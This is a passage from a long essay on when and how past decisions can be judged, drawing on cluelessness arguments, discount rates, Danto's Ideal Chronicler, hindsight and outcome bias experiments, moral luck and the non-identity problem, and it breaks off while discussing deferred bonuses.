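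The argument holds only if the stated odds are right. If the risky procedure hurt three of the first five patients, the doctor should doubt the one-in-ten figure, because at those odds a result that bad would occur less than 1% of the time.

The argument also depends on the next choice resembling the last one. The health officers who chose DDT in 1945 may deserve praise, but that is no guide to what to spray today, because many mosquitoes can now survive DDT.

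Judging a decision only by the information available at the time doesn't quite make the verdict final either, because historians keep learning what that information was. KwaZulu-Natal's switch away from DDT in 1996 looks sensible because tests had shown that the substitute worked equally well. If a forgotten memo turned up in which a scientist had warned the province about resistant mosquitoes, the verdict on the officials would get worse, thirty years after they chose. Even a secure verdict on their choice, given what they knew, would leave open whether the province ended up better off.

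### Solon's advice and Aristotle's doubts

In Herodotus's *Histories*, the Athenian lawmaker Solon visits Croesus, the rich king of Lydia. Croesus asks who is the happiest man Solon has met, expecting to hear his own name. Solon names Tellus, an ordinary Athenian who saw his grandchildren grow up and died fighting for his city. He won't call anyone happy before they die, because until then they could still lose everything. Croesus later loses a son in a hunting accident and his kingdom to the Persians. Applied to a decision, Solon's advice would be to wait until its effects are over before judging it.

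In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle raised two difficulties with waiting until people die to call them happy. The first is that it would then never be correct to call them happy while they were. The second is that death may not settle the question, since most people think it matters to the dead, at least a little, whether their children prosper or end in disgrace. It would be odd if a dead man kept switching between happy and wretched as his descendants' luck changed, but also odd if their luck made no difference to him. Aristotle answered that happiness depends mainly on how a person acts, which luck can't easily undo, and that the fortunes of descendants affect the dead too little to change whether they count as happy.

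Both difficulties are worse for public decisions. Anyone who followed Solon's rule of waiting for the end would have refused in 1990 to say that the Green Revolution was saving children's lives, although it was. A policy also has no death to mark its end. In *Knowledge and Narrative*, van den Akker treats consequences as part of an action, which makes it hard to say when an action ends. Historians solve this by telling a story with an ending, but they choose the ending themselves. Aristotle's solution works only if a decision's distant effects are faint, and the effects on groundwater under Punjab plainly aren't.

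### Effects that nobody can foresee

Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, gives a good reason to think that the remote effects of an action don't fade, although the philosopher J. J. C. Smart thought they usually do. If you stop to help an old lady across the road, you delay other people by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which sperm reaches the egg, so a different child is born. Everything that child and its descendants do is partly an effect of your stopping, and the number of people whose existence depends on your stopping grows with each generation.

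We also can't expect these effects to cancel out. If each one is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, the typical size of their sum grows with the square root of their number, to about 8 after a hundred effects and about 800 after a million. After a million effects, the sum is negative enough to outweigh a known benefit of 10 in nearly half of cases.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) sets out James Lenman's 2000 argument against consequentialism, the view that only consequences make an act right or wrong. Many important actions affect who is born, and many trivial actions lead to actions that do. The effects of all these actions spread very widely and nobody can trace them, so the effects we can foresee are a tiny fraction of the total. Lenman concluded that we have no idea which actions are right under consequentialism, and that a moral theory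 has to offer more guidance than that.

Greaves accepts that, if we count all effects for all time, we can never be much more than 50% confident that one act will turn out better than another. But this doesn't affect the ex ante comparison. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. The unforeseeable effects therefore add nothing to the expected value of either act. In the example with steps of +1 and −1, the expected total is still +10 after a million steps.

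Lenman had objected in advance that this reply treats two possibilities as equally likely because we have no reason to favour either, a principle that can produce contradictions. If you know nothing about the colour of a book, you could give "red" a probability of one half, because the book is either red or not, or one tenth, because red is one of ten colours on your list. Greaves answers that the contradictions rule out only an unrestricted version of the principle. Medical researchers rely on a similar principle when they begin a trial with no view about which drug is better. The stories about the dictator also match each other exactly, unlike the colours.

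The reply fails where there are real reasons on both sides. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bed nets against malaria. Saving a child's life also changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. The arguments aren't symmetrical, so we can't simply cancel them out. Greaves explores the idea that a rational person should then hold a range of probabilities, with the nets doing more good than harm under some and more harm than good under others. In such cases even the ex ante verdict is unsettled. Waiting may not settle it either. Economists have now estimated the Green Revolution's effect on population, but people still disagree about whether that effect was good.

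Other philosophers have tried to limit the damage:

- Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, compares Lenman's argument to scepticism about the outside world, which few people take as a reason to deny that there is one.
- *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) argues on statistical grounds that some patterns of action tend to have better results, even if we can't follow the effects of a single act.
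- Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, points out that a child's existence thirty years later depends on countless other details as much as on your helping the old lady, so it is arbitrary to call your help the cause.
- Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, develop rules for setting aside the consequences about which one is clueless.

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) is less hopeful, and argues that Greaves's distinction between the easy and the hard cases breaks down.

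For someone who evaluates past policies, Friederich's point is probably the most useful. It gives a reason to count an effect that would have followed under many different circumstances, such as fewer deaths from a less toxic pesticide, and to leave out the dictator. But it doesn't give Solon a final date, because the effects of a decision continue long after anyone can trace them and never run out.

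### How a discount rate picks the date

Economists can discount later effects so that those far enough in the future count for almost nothing in their calculations. With a yearly discount rate of r, they divide an effect in year t by (1 + r)^t. At 3%, an effect in year 100 counts for about a nineteenth of its size, and at 1% it counts for more than a third.

The invented decision gains 10 a year for ten years, loses 4 a year for the next forty, and then gains 1 a year forever. It looks quite different at different discount rates.

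| Discount rate | Total at year 10 | Total at year 50 | Years that end with a negative total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +100 | −60 | 36 to 109 |
| 1% | +94.7 | −24.2 | 41 to 100 |
| 2% | +89.8 | +0.1 | none |
| 3% | +85.3 | +16.5 | none |

At a discount rate of 1%, the total turns negative in year 41 and returns to zero in year 101. At 3%, it never turns negative. The early gains are then worth 85.3 and the forty years of losses only 68.8, because the losses come later and are discounted more. The dividing line is almost exactly 2%, so an analyst who uses that rate or a higher one will approve of the decision at every horizon.

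An analyst who discounts an endless future still chooses a date, in effect, by choosing the discount rate. At 3%, half the weight falls within about the first 23 years. At 1%, it takes about 70 years. Two officials who disagree about whether to use 1% or 3% therefore disagree, perhaps without realizing it, about how many decades should count.

One advantage of a constant discount rate is that analysts who count the same effects up to the same horizon reach the same verdict, whichever year they use to value those effects. Suppose one analyst discounts everything back to the day of the decision, and another converts everything to its value in year 50. The second analyst's figures are all larger by the same factor, (1 + r)^50, where r is the discount rate, so the two totals always have the same sign.

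The reasons for discounting are stronger for money than for lives. Money grows if people invest it, and later generations may be richer. Neither fact makes a death in 2070 less bad than a death today. High rates can also make a distant disaster count for almost nothing. At 3% a year, a harm of 1,000 units in year 200 counts as 2.7 units today.

### A total that never settles

Without discounting, the running total of a decision's effects may never stop changing sign. Suppose the effects are +1, −2, +4, −8 and so on, each twice the size of the last and in the opposite direction. The running totals are then +1, −1, +3, −5, +11, −21 and so on, so the verdict reverses every time.

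Averaging the totals helps in milder cases. If the effects are +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on, the total alternates between 1 and 0, and the running average of the totals approaches one half, which is a weak verdict in favour. For the doubling stream, the averages are 1, 0, 1, −0.5, 1.8, −2, 4.4 and −6.8, so they also swing more and more widely.

Another method is to compare the average effect per year in the long run. This also fails for the doubling stream, and *Impartial utilitarianism on infinite utility streams* (2025) acknowledges that some streams have no such average. The invented decision does have one, but it is +1 a year whatever happened in the first fifty years. A rule based only on that average would ignore any famine that eventually ended, however long it lasted.

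The overtaking criterion, which economists proposed in 1965, does better. It ranks one option above another if its running total stays ahead from some date on. The invented decision passes this test, since its undiscounted total stays positive after year 110. The doubling stream has no such date, so the criterion doesn't rank that decision against its alternative.

A cleverer rule won't remove that gap. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) explains that any ranking of endless streams that meets two mild conditions must either leave some pairs unranked or depend on the axiom of choice. The first condition is that a stream is better if it is better in some period and worse in none. The second is that swapping the effects of a finite number of periods makes no difference. The axiom of choice, a principle of set theory, can guarantee that a complete ranking exists but gives no way to write it down,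 so an evaluator couldn't use that ranking. The paper favours sums that can take infinite values. These let an evaluator say how much better one endless stream is than another, but any definite order they give is the same as the overtaking criterion's.

How much this matters depends on how fast the effects grow. If each step of the doubling stream takes a year, the total settles only with a discount rate above 100%. If each step takes a generation of 25 years, the effects grow by 2.8% a year. Discounting at 3% then keeps the total positive at every step, and it settles at about +0.5, but at 1% the verdict keeps reversing forever. Nothing on a finite planet doubles indefinitely, but a decision-maker who faces only a few such reversals has the same trouble choosing when to stop counting.

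### The ideal chronicler

All these sums assume that once an effect has happened, an evaluator can make a final record of it. The American philosopher Arthur Danto argued in the 1960s that no record of an event is ever final.

Danto imagined an Ideal Chronicler who knows everything that happens as it happens, even in other people's minds, and records it immediately. In May 1618 the chronicler would record that Protestant nobles had thrown three Catholic officials out of a window in Prague. But the chronicler couldn't write "The Thirty Years War began in 1618", because the rest of the war hadn't happened yet. Danto called this a narrative sentence, meaning one that refers to at least two events at different times and describes the earlier one. Similarly, the chronicler could record Newton's birth but couldn't write that a great physicist had been born. *Fixity of the Past. The Past Changes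 but Events Dont* notes that the chronicler couldn't even write that one event caused another.

Even the fullest possible record of 1618, made in 1618, would leave out some truths about that year, because later events keep creating more of them. Roth (2012) writes in *The Pasts* that the list of true statements about a time "does not close" at that time. Danto concluded that a complete description of an event would have to place it in all the right stories, including ones that haven't happened yet. We can't give such a description, he wrote, because "we are temporally provincial with regard to the future" (quoted in *What did Danto show?*).

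In *Danto's Dialectic*, Haddock argues that the chronicler is less limited than this suggests. If the chronicle continues to 1648, it contains both the start and the end of the war, and any reader can connect the two. It lacks only what happens after its latest entry. *What did Danto show?* adds that the problem isn't special to history. A biologist can't tell whether a split in a population has begun a new species until many generations later. The problem also has little practical importance, since everyone already knows that questions about unfinished events have to wait.

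Descriptions also go out of date because people acquire new concepts, according to the same article. In 1831 Charles Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick spent hours examining rocks in a Welsh valley for fossils and missed the marks that a glacier had left all around them. The marks were already evidence of a glacier, but Darwin hadn't learned to see them that way.

### Does the past itself change?

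In 1997 David Weberman went further than Danto and argued that past events themselves change, as well as our descriptions of them. His main example, summarized in First Things' *Nonfixity of past*, is Yigal Amir's shooting of the Israeli prime minister, Yitzhak Rabin, in November 1995. Amir's act was a shooting at first and became a killing when Rabin died later that night. It seems wrong to say that the killing went on until Rabin's death, because Amir was already under arrest by then. Weberman thought it made more sense to say that the earlier event had changed. He accepted that one layer of the past, such as the movement of Amir's arm, is fixed, but thought that some of what the movement amounted to could still change.

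The usual objection is that the shooting itself did not change. When a girl outgrows her father, he becomes shorter than her without shrinking. Philosophers call this a "Cambridge change", a change only in how one thing relates to another. *Fixity of the Past* illustrates the objection by comparing time with space. The Earth is 384,400 km from the Moon, but it would be nonsense to say that the Earth acquires this property at the Moon's location. Virmajoki (2025), in *Defeating the Ideal Chronicler*, similarly argues that Danto's thought experiment confuses the properties of events with the relations between them.

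Weberman replied that some relations are real properties. According to First Things' *Cambridge Non-Events*, his examples include having monetary value and being the beginning of a new epoch. In *Past Facts and the Nature of History*, Currie and Swaim (2021) agree that past events gain new properties as history continues, but deny that historians create those properties by describing them. Roth thinks historians partly make the past, because nothing counts as an event until someone classifies it. Currie and Swaim answer that an event can look different under different descriptions, but its existence doesn't depend on any of them.

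This dispute affects verdicts less than it may seem. An evaluator who counts the man's death gets the same total whether the shooting became a killing or merely led to a death. Danto's argument shows that someone who judges a decision in year 10 can't have the whole story, even with perfect knowledge of the first ten years, but it doesn't show that the verdict will change. For example, it became true in 1972 that Müller had won his Nobel Prize 24 years before the American restrictions on DDT, but that fact adds nothing to DDT's benefits or harms. A verdict stays open only as long as later events could change its sign, even if they can still add to the description of the decision after that.

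### The end of history

At the end of history, every effect of a decision would be on record. Kant hoped that a future thinker would discover the course of history as a whole, and Danto intended his argument about narrative sentences to show that nobody could. Haddock thinks the argument needs another step. A historian writing about 1618 has to know what came later but doesn't have to live later, so a person with reliable knowledge of the future could write narrative sentences early. Still, nobody has such knowledge, and a verdict reached at the end of history would come too late for anyone to use.

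Even a complete record would contain only what happened, while a verdict also requires knowing what would have happened under the alternative. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, argues that often there is no such fact. Suppose you helped an old lady instead of going to the pub. If coin tosses are really a matter of chance, there is no fact about how the next coin someone tossed would have landed if you had gone to the pub. The same goes for which children people would have conceived and everything those children would have done. Even if the laws of physics settle everything in advance, "going to the pub" is too vague to determine what would have followed, because arriving a thousandth of a second later could have led to a different set of people.

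Hájek considers whether consequentialists could escape his argument by counting only short-term effects that aren't too specific, or by comparing the probabilities of outcomes. Evaluators already do something like this. For example, economists estimate how many infants would have died without the new wheat and rice, but don't claim to know which ones. Hájek's argument is powerful against a total of a decision's effects over all time, but much weaker against estimates like these.

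There is probably no final verdict on everything a decision led to, but a narrower question can have a final answer. For example, nothing that happens after 2015 can change whether Sri Lanka's bans on toxic pesticides reduced suicides between 1995 and 2015, though better records could still correct the estimate.

### Defending a choice from every later date

Before making a decision, people can consider how it might look at later dates. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls his method for doing this hypothetical retrospection. The decision-maker imagines several ways the future could go, picks a later point in each, and asks whether the choice would be defensible from there. This judgment must use the information available when the choice was made and the decision-maker's present values. The aim is to find an option that is acceptable from all of these points.

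One of Hansson's examples is a factory owner who installs an expensive fire alarm in a temporary building. If no fire breaks out, the owner can still defend the alarm, because a fire was possible and the alarm could have saved lives. If there is a fire, the owner may wish the building had sprinklers too, but can reply that a fire was unlikely and that sprinklers would have used money needed elsewhere. In each future the owner can cite the other possible futures, so bad luck alone does not make the decision wrong under this method.

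Hansson also says the imagined date should be late enough that the results of every option are known. Suppose you can have €10,000 in a month, or a ticket with an even chance of winning €30,000 in a year. After a month, you'd know the result of the first option but not the second, so the comparison is fair only if you imagine looking back after a year.

The method would have been useful in 1976. Hansson advises looking for the future in which each option would be hardest to defend. Mass vaccination would have been hardest to defend if some people had died from the vaccine and no epidemic had come. Doing nothing would have been hardest to defend if 1918 had repeated itself, and making the vaccine and storing it if the flu had spread faster than health workers could vaccinate. To compare those three futures, the committee would at least have had to discuss storing the vaccine.

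It is less clear that the method can choose between them. Hansson admits that full acceptability is often impossible, because people nearly always learn something from a serious accident that makes their earlier precautions look inadequate. The fallback is to pick the option whose least defensible future is easiest to defend. A very unlikely future can then strongly influence the choice. Hansson lets people argue that a future is improbable but gives no formula for how much this should count, so two careful people may reach opposite conclusions. They may also choose what is easiest to excuse over what is likely to do the most good, like a doctor who orders needless tests to guard against a lawsuit.

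Hansson limits the search by assuming that the differences between options usually shrink as the future becomes more uncertain. Greaves's argument suggests that differences in expected effects do shrink in the easy cases, but differences in actual effects do not. For something like nuclear waste, a choice may be hardest to defend in the distant future.

A sceptic could also ask why anyone should imagine looking back on a decision from the future, when they would do so with the information and values they already have. Hansson replies that picturing the aftermath makes people take it more seriously. That is plausible, but he had no data on whether it leads to better decisions. Nor can imagining the future give decision-makers values they don't yet hold. A surgeon who performed lobotomies in the 1940s could have imagined many futures and defended the operation in all of them, because the surgeon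 would still have counted a quiet patient as a success.

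## Do later judges see better, or only differently?

A doctor reading a lobotomy surgeon's notes today can find out what became of the patients, and cares more than the surgeon did about whether they consented. This seems to make the doctor a better judge of the operation. But knowing how a decision turned out distorts people's sense of how predictable the result was. A decision that affects a whole society also helps shape the people who later judge it. So a later verdict deserves more weight than an early one on some points and less on others.

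### How knowing the result changes the odds

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff ran the classic experiments on this in Israel. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), students read short accounts of obscure events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Some students read only the account. Others also read a final sentence that presented one of the four outcomes as what had happened, though it usually wasn't.

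Students who didn't know the result gave the British a 34% chance of winning. Those who read that the British had won put the chance at 57%. Reading that an outcome had happened raised its estimated chance in all 24 comparisons of this kind, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. It also affected how students weighed the evidence. According to the account, British officers had learned caution only after some sharp defeats. Students who believed the British had won thought this detail mattered much more than students who believed the Gurkhas had won.

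Part of this shift could be sensible, since a British victory is some evidence that the British were strong. So Fischhoff asked other students to answer as if they didn't know the result, and another group to guess what uninformed students had answered. Knowing the result should have made no difference to either task, yet it raised the estimates by 9.2 points in the first and 8.7 in the second. This is hindsight bias. The guessing task resembles what historians do when they ask what officials could have foreseen.

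FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the experiment, with mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021) found a clear effect of 0.60 standard deviations among 890 people. The other two attempts failed. In one of them, *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) tested 431 Brazilians and found an effect of only 0.12 when they pooled all their comparisons. The size of the bias for short passages about obscure wars is therefore uncertain, but researchers have also found the bias among surgeons, nurses and voters.

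In the experiment most relevant to public decisions, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995, *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*) played a half-hour recording with slides to 76 Stanford students. One group heard a planning hearing on whether a city should pay an operator to watch a drawbridge it had built through the winter, in case ice and debris got caught under it and caused a flood. Two other groups heard the same evidence presented at a trial. The city had decided against the operator, the river had flooded a bakery, and its owner was suing.

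All the students applied a rule from American negligence law, which requires a precaution if it costs less than the harm multiplied by the chance of the harm. If an operator costs a tenth as much as a flood, for example, the city should hire one when the chance of a flood is above 10%. In Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023), 24% of the students who judged without knowing about the flood thought the city should hire an operator. Of those who knew the flood had happened, 57% thought the city was negligent for not hiring one. The groups had only about 25 members each, but the gap is large.

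Real courts make this mistake too. *I Knew It All Along* (Conklin, 2022) describes a 1931 New Jersey case in which a judge penalized an estate's executors for not selling its shares before the 1929 crash. The judge thought it had been common knowledge that "a crash was almost sure to occur", but if it had been, share prices would already have fallen.

A bad outcome can still be legitimate evidence about the risk, but *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, argues that courts have no consistent way of using it. Suppose a city's engineers think the yearly chance of a flood is equally likely to be 5% or 20%, so their best estimate is 12.5%. If the river floods in the first winter, the higher figure becomes four times as likely as the lower one, and the best estimate rises to 17%. The city should use 17% to plan for the next winter, but anyone judging its original decision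 should use 12.5%, because nobody had grounds for a higher figure at the time.

### Blaming people for bad luck

People show outcome bias when they rate a decision by how it turned out, even though everyone agrees on the odds. Baron and Hershey asked 20 students to rate the physician's decision from −3 to +3 in the bypass case, where 8% of patients die from the operation. The average rating was 0.85 if the patient lived and −0.05 if he died. The students had read that the physician knew no more than they did, but they might not have believed it.

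A later experiment in the same series used simple gambles to remove that doubt. A man could take $200 or spin a fair roulette wheel for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to +30, students rated the decision to gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They rated the decision to take the $200 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. So learning how the alternative would have turned out can also bias a judge.

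This effect has held up better than Fischhoff's. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) gave the bypass case to 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. They rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average when the patient lived and 0.45 when he died, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient had made the decision himself, the difference was 0.77 standard deviations.

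It is less clear that everyone was making a mistake by their own standards. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their students whether outcomes should count, and seven said no, although those seven still showed the bias. In the larger study only 44 people said no, though some of the others may have thought the question was about possible outcomes, which should count. The 44 still rated the decision 0.75 points higher when the patient lived. Anyone who assembles a panel to review an old decision should therefore expect many members to think a bad result is a fair reason to mark it down, and the rest to mark it down even though they think the result shouldn't count.

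Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch asked people to look back on the 2012 London Olympics. People's ratings of the decision depended separately on how well they thought the Games had gone (outcome bias) and how foreseeable they thought this was (hindsight bias). Correcting one bias may therefore leave the other in place.

### Which corrections work

| Correction | Result with it | Result without it |
|---|---|---|
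| Asking people to ignore the outcome (Fischhoff) | Estimates 9.2 points too high | 10.8 points |
| A judge's warning during the trial, asking jurors to imagine other outcomes (Kamin and Rachlinski) | 56% blame the city | 58% |
| A warning before people hear the facts (Conklin) | Average estimate of 42% | 56% |
| Judging without knowing the outcome (Kamin and Rachlinski) | 24% want the precaution | 57% |

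Motivating people doesn't seem to reduce hindsight bias. Kamin and Rachlinski's review of earlier research lists urging people to try harder and rewarding them for unbiased answers among the methods that failed. Asking people to explain how things could have turned out differently has reduced the bias in several experiments, but Conklin cites one in which it made no difference to practising judges.

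Conklin's own result is the most encouraging for a simple warning, but it comes from a single online survey of 132 people, who read a short story about either a practical joke or a political rally that led to injury. No group judged the risk without knowing about the injury, so the warning could have made people's estimates too low. Fischhoff's *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) concludes that warnings have no discernible effect, but that helping people reconstruct the earlier point of view might work. One successful instruction that Conklin describes did something like this by listing things an auditor could not have known, such as a deepening recession, and telling jurors that using them would be unfair. A shorter version that only defined hindsight bias failed.

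Keeping the outcome from the judge is the most dependable correction. This is difficult in a trial, because jurors can guess that somebody got hurt, but easier in a review of an old policy. To judge KwaZulu-Natal's switch away from DDT in 1996, an evaluator could give malaria specialists elsewhere that year's test results, without the province or date, and ask what they would do. Nobody can do this with a case as famous as the American DDT ban, so the next best evidence is minutes, forecasts and objections written before the outcome. Interviews with the people involved are a poor substitute. In another study that Fischhoff describes, people predicted what would happen on President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Months later, they overestimated the odds they had given to events they believed had happened.

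### Gauguin and moral luck

A judge could avoid both biases and still disagree with the decision-maker because the two care about different things. The philosopher Bernard Williams explored this in 1976 with a story loosely based on the painter Paul Gauguin. Williams's Gauguin leaves his family for Tahiti to become a great artist, without knowing whether he has the talent. Williams thought only success could justify this choice, so any justification has to come afterwards. The kind of failure matters too. If an injury on the voyage stops Gauguin from painting, his project is never tested. If he paints for years and is mediocre, he was wrong about the one thing that could have justified leaving. Williams didn't expect the family to accept the justification even if Gauguin succeeded.

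Thomas Nagel replied with a more general puzzle, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004). Most people think we deserve blame only for what we control. Suppose two drivers forget to have their brakes checked and both sets of brakes fail, but only one driver has a child in front of the car. We blame that driver more, although the two differ only in luck. Luck also affects the situations people face and their characters. Someone who collaborated with the Nazis might have lived blamelessly if an employer had moved them to Argentina in 1929. Nagel saw that if we set aside everything that depends on luck, there may be nothing left to judge, and he thought the problem had no solution.

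David Enoch and Andrei Marmor argued in 2007 that luck doesn't change how much blame anyone deserves. A driver who kills a child owes the parents things that the lucky driver doesn't, and a decent person would feel far worse about it. On their view, people mistake these differences for a difference in blame. This is a good answer for luck in how decisions turn out. A government whose sensible vaccination programme injures some people should compensate them, without having to admit that it chose badly. The answer is harder to accept for luck in circumstances, because it seems to make the emigrant to Argentina as blameworthy as the collaborator for crimes the emigrant never had the chance to commit.

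### Later values, earlier information

In *Partiality and Retrospective Justification*, Salow distinguishes two ways Gauguin can look back on his decision to leave his family. In unrestricted retrospective evaluation, he uses everything he now knows and values. In restricted retrospective evaluation, he uses his present values but only the information he had when he left. Salow tests the distinction on Gauguin's story, two variations of it and a separate case about adoption. In Salow's main version of the story, painting is just a hobby for Gauguin when he leaves, so he can say little in defence of his decision at the time.

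| Case | What happens | Restricted verdict | Unrestricted verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauguin | He leaves to paint, comes to live for art, and succeeds | For | For |
| The gambler | He bets the family's savings on a single roulette number and wins | Against | For |
| The ill-fated painter | He comes to live for art, then an illness ends his career | For | Against |
| Adoption | A couple choose a baby for his smile and come to love him | For | For |

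The gambler is glad he bet, but it would be outrageous to excuse him because he won. The ill-fated painter wishes he had stayed at home but still thinks art was worth attempting. Salow takes these reactions to show that the restricted verdict is the one that matters for blame, since luck at roulette or with illness can't change it.

In the adoption case, nobody learns anything important. A couple can adopt Alfred, who would otherwise have a hard but decent life, or Bob, who would otherwise have a miserable one. They choose Alfred because he has a cute smile, knowing that this isn't a good enough reason. Years later they love Alfred as their son, so they have special reason to care about his welfare and are very glad they chose him.

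Salow still thinks the couple acted wrongly, because they should have been guided by the reasons they had then, and claims only that remorse would now be out of place. Salow supports this with another story, in which Omar can sail to one island to save your daughter or to another to save three other children. He has no special tie to any of them, so he ought to save the three, but he saves your daughter. You can admit that he did wrong, but it would be strange for you to blame him, since you would rightly have done the same. Salow thinks the couple stand in the same relation to their younger selves as you do to Omar. Salow adds, more tentatively, that if the couple shouldn't feel remorse, other people shouldn't demand it by blaming them.

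That last step is doubtful for public decisions. Reviewers of a policy want to know whether to choose the same way next time, and the officials' feelings have little to do with that. Salow is also unsure whether Bob may blame the couple. A public body would owe Bob as much concern as Alfred, but it would never hear from him if it asked only the families who had adopted.

Salow's account also limits how much later values can change a verdict. It counts only values that have a genuine claim on the person, since any act looks right to someone with perverse enough priorities. Those claims differ between people mainly because their relationships and personal projects differ. A stranger's health or rights matter to everyone, in 1950 as much as today. So restricted evaluation doesn't entitle each generation to approve of a policy just because it has grown fond of the results.

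### "I'll be glad I did it"

If being glad later justified a choice, people could decide by predicting which option they would be glad they chose. Elizabeth Harman argued in 2009 that this is bad reasoning. Suppose the parents of a deaf baby are considering a cochlear implant, a device that gives some hearing. They might think they should refuse it because their child will then grow up to have a life in the deaf community that they all treasure, and they will be glad they refused. Harman accepts that they may well be glad, and reasonably. But they will be glad because they love the person their child has become, and people can reasonably prefer the actual life of someone they love to a life that would have been better.

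The same argument would support the opposite choice. Parents who accept the implant will love the child who grows up with it, and a couple who adopted Bob would be just as glad to have him. If people would be glad whichever option they chose, their gladness can't show which was better.

R. Jay Wallace's book *The View from Here* (2013) explains why such gladness is hard to escape. Someone who had a baby at fourteen may believe that she should have waited. But she can't wholeheartedly wish that she had, because then the child she loves would not exist. Wallace argues that affirming something without reservation commits you to affirming whatever it depended on, even if that was wrong. So the mother's inability to regret her decision doesn't vindicate it. Wallace applies the same argument to people whose comfortable lives depend on past injustice. Their position is much closer to that of someone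 judging an old policy.

### Judges whom the policy created

Derek Parfit gave the non-identity problem its best-known form in 1984. He imagined a society that can either conserve its resources or use them up. Using them up makes life a little better for a couple of centuries and much worse after that. The choice also affects whom people meet and when they have children, so eventually nobody alive would have existed under the other policy. If their lives are still worth living, it is hard to say that using up the resources harmed them.

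Suppose people born later would have a quality of life of 40 if society used up its resources and 80 if it conserved them, where any life above zero is worth living. The people at 40 could all reasonably be glad of the policy that led to their existence, but the people at 80 could be just as glad of conservation. An evaluator therefore can't use unanimous approval to decide which policy was better. Parfit thought that if the same number of people would live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than the others would have been. The evaluator has to compare the two outcomes, 40 and 80, rather than rely on the approval of the people who exist.

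The Green Revolution helped determine who is alive to judge it, because it changed how many children people had and which of them survived. An Indian who owes a parent's survival to cheap wheat has reason to be grateful, but that gratitude is weak evidence of whether India subsidized fertilizer too heavily. The babies who died because of fertilizer in the water can't give their view.

People also adjust their wishes to what they can get. Jon Elster named his 1983 book on the subject *Sour Grapes*, after the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Amartya Sen found an example in a health survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. In the survey, 48.5% of widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of widows did, even though the widows' position was generally much worse. An evaluator who relied on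 these answers would have concluded that the widows needed hardly any help.

Adaptation can also make a successful policy look worse than it was, because later judges take its benefits for granted. Parents who have never seen a child die of malaria may give DDT little credit for that and notice mainly the harm it did to birds.

### Do values improve?

Later values are sometimes better than earlier ones. A slaveholder's verdict on slavery, for example, deserves less weight than ours. Some philosophers see a general trend. Peter Singer argued in *The Expanding Circle* (1981) that reasoning leads people to extend their concern from their own group to outsiders, and eventually to animals. If he is right, later judges should on average notice more of the people a decision hurt.

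The appearance of progress is weak evidence that later judges see better, though. Even if values drifted at random, each generation would tend to agree more with recent generations than with distant ones, and could easily think that history had been moving towards its own views. Some changes are plainly for the worse. In 1927 the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilization, and many educated people who supported such laws thought themselves more enlightened than their grandparents.

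The case for a later value has to rest on something other than its date. The case against slavery rests on the suffering of the enslaved, which slaveholders could see and had a financial interest in ignoring. Patients' consent also mattered in 1940, and doctors' later concern for it didn't come from lobotomy reshaping their values. By contrast, a Punjabi village that has grown wheat and rice for two generations might now treasure that way of life partly because of the policy that encouraged those crops. If the village had gone on growing millet, it would probably treasure that instead.

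If a decision shaped the values of the people who later judge it, that is a reason to check those values, but not enough to reject them. Compulsory schooling produces adults who think schooling is valuable, and they are right. They can defend it by pointing to benefits an unschooled person would also want, such as being able to read a contract. The best witnesses are often people who have lived under both arrangements, such as farmers who grew millet before 1966 and wheat afterwards, though their values will have adapted too.

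### How to use a later verdict

Later judges' main advantage is that they know the decision's effects, and an evaluator should normally prefer their evidence on those effects. The evaluator should check later judges' values and their view of what was foreseeable before relying on either.

- **Effects.** Use the later counts of deaths, incomes or water levels, with the usual checks on the data. Make sure they include people who can't speak for themselves, such as those who died. Don't use a survey of how satisfied people are as a substitute.
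- **Foreseeability.** Disregard any later statement that the result was obvious unless a document from before the result supports it. Where possible, give the original evidence to people who don't know what happened and ask them to decide. If they split evenly, treat the decision as one that reasonable people could have made either way.
- **Attachment.** Ask whether people would be equally glad if the other option had won. If they would, leave their gladness out of the comparison between the options.
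- **Changed values.** Ask the later judges for a reason that someone could have understood when the decision was made, such as harm to a group that nobody consulted. If they have one, use the later value. If they can say only that attitudes have changed, give the verdict under both sets of values.

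## Setting the date: what waiting teaches and what it costs

Waiting usually gives an evaluator better evidence about a decision's effects. In the meantime, though, a harmful policy keeps doing harm, a good one spreads too slowly, and the officials responsible may retire before anyone can praise or blame them. No date allows a final verdict on everything, so the evaluator has to choose one by weighing what they would learn from another year against the drawbacks of waiting. Economists have analyzed this choice carefully in the case of bonuses.

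### When to pay for work that shows its quality slowly

A loan officer can check applicants carefully or approve them without checking, and the bank can't tell which until borrowers repay or default. In *Only Time Will Tell*, Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2021) worked out when an employer in this position should pay a bonus. In their model, the employee acts once, signals about the act arrive over time, and waiting is costly because the employee is more impatient than the employer. If the officer discounts later money by 8% a year and the bank by 5%, each year of delay adds about 3% to what the bank must spend to keep the bonus worth the same to the officer.

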